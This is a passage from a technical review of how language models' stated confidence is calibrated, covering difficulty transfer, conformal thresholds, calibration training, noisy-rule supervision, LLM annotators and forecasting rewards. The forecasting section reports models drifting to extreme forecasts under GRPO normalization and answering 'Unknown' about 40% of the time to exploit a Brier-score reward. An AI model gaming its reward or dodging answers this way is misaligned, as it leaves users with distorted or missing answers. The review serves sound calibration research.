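The correction halves the error on harder questions but quadruples it on easier ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found this asymmetry in real data. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, consistently improved calibration on a harder version called GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

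Labels on easy questions are better than nothing for an overconfident model, but they are likely to leave it overconfident on hard questions. They are also less informative, because a small random sample of easy questions contains few confident mistakes. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* suggests favoring wrong answers when choosing the sample. However, a calibrator fitted to a sample with too many mistakes will be underconfident unless the answers are reweighted to correct for the selection.

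The remaining error matters most when a system uses confidence to decide whether to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a method in which the model answers only when a score based on token probabilities passes a threshold. The method uses labelled examples to set the threshold, which should keep the risk of error below a chosen limit. When the threshold was set using easy examples, a Qwen model's risk on hard examples was 0.233, well above the limit.

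That test used a separate reference model to decide which examples were hard. When the same score was used for both difficulty and the threshold instead, the easy threshold rejected every hard example and the transfer looked perfectly safe. This was almost guaranteed, because "hard" meant having a poor score. A developer who sorts questions by the model's own confidence could easily mistake this result for evidence of safety.

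### Calibration training on new subjects

Training a model to state its confidence might transfer better than a fixed correction, since the model can learn to recognize its own uncertainty. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled ten answers to each training question and calculated s, the share that matched the most common answer. The target for the model's stated confidence was

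target = a(s) + noise

where a(s) is the measured accuracy of all the questions with the same s, and the noise is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. In their example, agreement of 8 in 10 corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.35, so the model learns to state about 0.35.

Here the labels only set the scale. They determine one accuracy for each possible value of s, and agreement determines everything else. The 4,800 training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini on three datasets not used in training. The "both" column is for a model that also learned to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

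| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, both | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Ranking improved on all three datasets, but ECE rose on TruthfulQA, where the model was initially best calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues don't mark that rise as statistically significant. The choice of training questions may have caused it. Many questions had complete agreement, and the researchers dropped a lot of them to balance the values of s, which lowered accuracy in the training set. A model trained on unusually difficult questions may become underconfident on a test with only two options per question.

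The balancing also affects the results on familiar subjects. ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K and from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, but those test sets had the same artificial mix as the training data. The errors of 0.13 to 0.20 on new subjects are a better guide to what a user would see.

Training a model to express confidence in one way, either by stating it or by comparing questions, didn't carry over to the other. Training only on comparisons left ECE on MetaMedQA slightly higher than before, at 0.27, which is unsurprising because comparisons contain no numbers. But it didn't improve the ranking of the model's stated confidence either, and training on stated confidence gave no consistent benefit in comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns a separate routine for each.

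*CALIBER* (2026) also reports partial transfer. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration improved on graduate-level science and trivia questions, but where accuracy was lowest, some methods favoured calibration and others favoured ranking.

Difficulty affects calibration even within a single subject. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models trained on mathematics with a Brier-score reward. They were underconfident on MATH-500, with an ECE of 7.5%, and overconfident on the harder MinervaMath, with an ECE of 23%. Adding supervised training on confidence before the reinforcement learning reduced these errors to 3.9% and 12%. On another test, the same change reduced ECE from 52% to 31%, which is still severe. These models had correctness labels throughout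 their training, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole reason for poor calibration on hard questions.

### Several noisy rules

In some fields, experts can write rules that are often right, even if they can't label many examples. For example, three rules might each give a yes-or-no answer to whether a medical abstract reports that a drug causes a side effect, one based on whether certain verbs appear, another on a database, and a third on how far apart the names of the drug and the side effect are.

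If the rules make independent mistakes and we know their accuracies, Bayes' rule combines the votes. Suppose the rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The first two vote yes and the third votes no:

odds of yes = (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 6.2

which is a probability of 86%. A language model that answers yes with 99% confidence is probably overconfident here.

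The accuracies don't have to come from labels. Write each vote as +1 or −1 and let cᵢⱼ be the average product of the votes of rules i and j, which is the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If mistakes are independent and equally common on yes and no cases,

cᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

where aᵢ is the accuracy of rule i. In the example, c₁₂ = 0.24, c₁₃ = 0.12 and c₂₃ = 0.08. All three can be observed without labels, and together they give the accuracy of the first rule:

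(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.36

So 2a₁ − 1 = 0.6 and a₁ = 0.8, as long as the rule is better than chance.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Calibration and Error Correction for Large Language Models via Pareto Optimal Self-Supervision*, used a more flexible version of this idea. They trained a small model to fit both the language model's answers and the rules' votes. They used the small model's disagreement with the language model as a risk score, which closely tracked the actual error rate on tasks that involved extracting relationships from text. The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

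The method's weak point is its assumption that the rules make independent errors. If the second rule just repeats the first one's vote, the odds in the example are 2.7 instead of 6.2, and the probability is 73%. Rules that look for the same keywords make the same mistakes, and their agreement makes them all look more accurate than they are. A few reliable labels help by providing a direct measure of each rule's accuracy. Rules also work only on tasks with recurring surface patterns, such as classifying clinical notes or contracts. Few useful rules exist for deciding whether a new proof is valid.

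### A stronger model as the annotator

A stronger model can label almost anything cheaply, but a fixed number of labels still requires a choice between labeling more prompts and labeling each prompt more times. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these options by training LLM judges to predict the probability that people would prefer one response to another. One training set had 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each, and the other had 50,000 prompts with one each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied all the labels, taking on a randomly chosen persona each time to imitate variation between people.

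Statistics favours one label per prompt when the aim is to learn the average preference among similar prompts. Suppose there are n prompts with m annotations each, the true probabilities p vary between prompts with variance v, and w is the average of p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated average is

(v + w/m) / n = (m × v + w) / B

where B = n × m is the total number of annotations. With B fixed, this is smallest at m = 1. For example, if p averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then v = 0.04 and w = 0.17. Ten annotations on each of 5,000 prompts are then worth about as much as 18,000 single annotations.

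The experiment is less conclusive than the formula because the training method changed along with the data. It used supervised fine-tuning for judges with ten annotations per prompt, and reinforcement learning with either a Brier-score or a logarithmic reward for judges with one.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Qwen2.5-7B: squared error | Qwen2.5-7B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
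| None; states confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 × 10, supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 50,000 × 1, Brier-score reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| 50,000 × 1, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

"Squared error" is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the share of ten annotations. Li and colleagues say that more prompts consistently worked better than more annotations, which they attribute to greater variety. More prompts did work better with the Brier-score reward, but with the logarithmic reward, the same 50,000 labels gave a higher ECE than supervised training for both models. The choice of reward therefore mattered at least as much as the data. Gemma's ECE was lowest with plain temperature scaling.

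If annotators err independently on 15% of answers, a majority vote of three errs on about 6%. Labelling each answer several times may therefore be worth the cost when errors are common and independent. It helps less if a single stronger model provides all three labels, because the model will often make the same error each time.

The main drawback is the teacher's biases. The labels in this experiment are Gemini's preferences, and the calibration test also used Gemini's labels, so a judge could score well by copying Gemini's mistakes. The test against people measured only agreement with their majority choice, which was about 73% for both models with the Brier-score reward. Those two models were only 47% and 45% accurate on a benchmark where one response in each pair was verifiably correct and each pair was judged in both orders. A judge calibrated to preferences can therefore still fail to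 recognize correct answers. The strongest models also have no stronger teacher to learn from.

### Questions that time resolves

Developers can check a model's forecasts without an expert who knows the answer, by comparing the probability the model gave an event with whether the event happened. They can avoid waiting for the outcome by using events that took place after the model's training data ends.

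In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model saw the questions in chronological order, each once, with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. Its reward was the negative Brier score of its forecast.

This reward favours honest probabilities, yet a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, drove many forecasts to 0 or 1. GRPO samples several forecasts per question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model samples forecasts of 0.9 and 1.0:

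| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.090 |
| Reward for 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.100 |
| Learning signal for 1.0, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.80 |
| Learning signal for 1.0, without division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |

The honest forecast scores higher on average, but the division makes a small gain count as much as a large loss, so the model learns to forecast 1.0. In the experiments, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts may also drift to the extremes after enough passes through the data, and mentions early stopping as one remedy.

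In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model without human-written questions. They generated 5,120 questions from news articles and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read later articles to determine what happened. The model, Qwen3-32B, made four forecasts per question and received a logarithmic score for each. A logarithmic score works here because the model can't raise its score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. The table shows both studies' results. The first row is for a model that also trained on 100,000 generated questions and took several forecasts per test question.

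| Test questions | Brier score | ECE | ECE of a perfect forecaster, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.036 |
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.074 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.057 |

The last column estimates the ECE from sampling noise alone, using the earlier formula, 0.4 × √(M/N), with ten groups. On the generated questions, the trained model's ECE is about what noise alone could produce. The Brier scores confirm that the improvement is real. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts didn't reduce its ECE, so the gain came from training.

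Polymarket's prices were still more accurate than these models' forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.151 on the same questions. Both studies come from Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose system generated the questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The labels themselves contain errors. *Future-as-Label* discards events that its resolver can't settle with high confidence, which probably removes many ambiguous cases. Information about outcomes can also leak into the data. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions with short answers, such as the name of a new prime minister, and found that more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made their model worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on events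 that happen after training. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live questions, and reports that accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days.

Chandak and colleagues have the most relevant result for other hard tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 news questions and tested it on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. Calibration improved on all three. Part of the gain may come from lower confidence overall, which would help any model that starts out overconfident.

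Their reward also adds 1 point for every correct answer, which addresses a weakness of the Brier-score reward on hard questions. With the Brier-score reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence earned so little. With the added point, raising the chance of being right from 2% to 5% increases the expected reward by 0.032 instead of 0.002, and stating the true probability as the confidence still maximizes the expected reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

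Forecasting can provide labels for court decisions, elections and economic statistics, including questions that no expert could answer at the time. These labels are biased toward events that newspapers report and that resolve soon, within days or weeks in *Future-as-Label*. Much of the uncertainty in forecasting is about the world, while uncertainty about a proof or a diagnosis is often about the model's own reasoning. No event on a known date shows whether a proof is flawed, so forecasting labels can help with proofs only if calibration learned from forecasting transfers to them.
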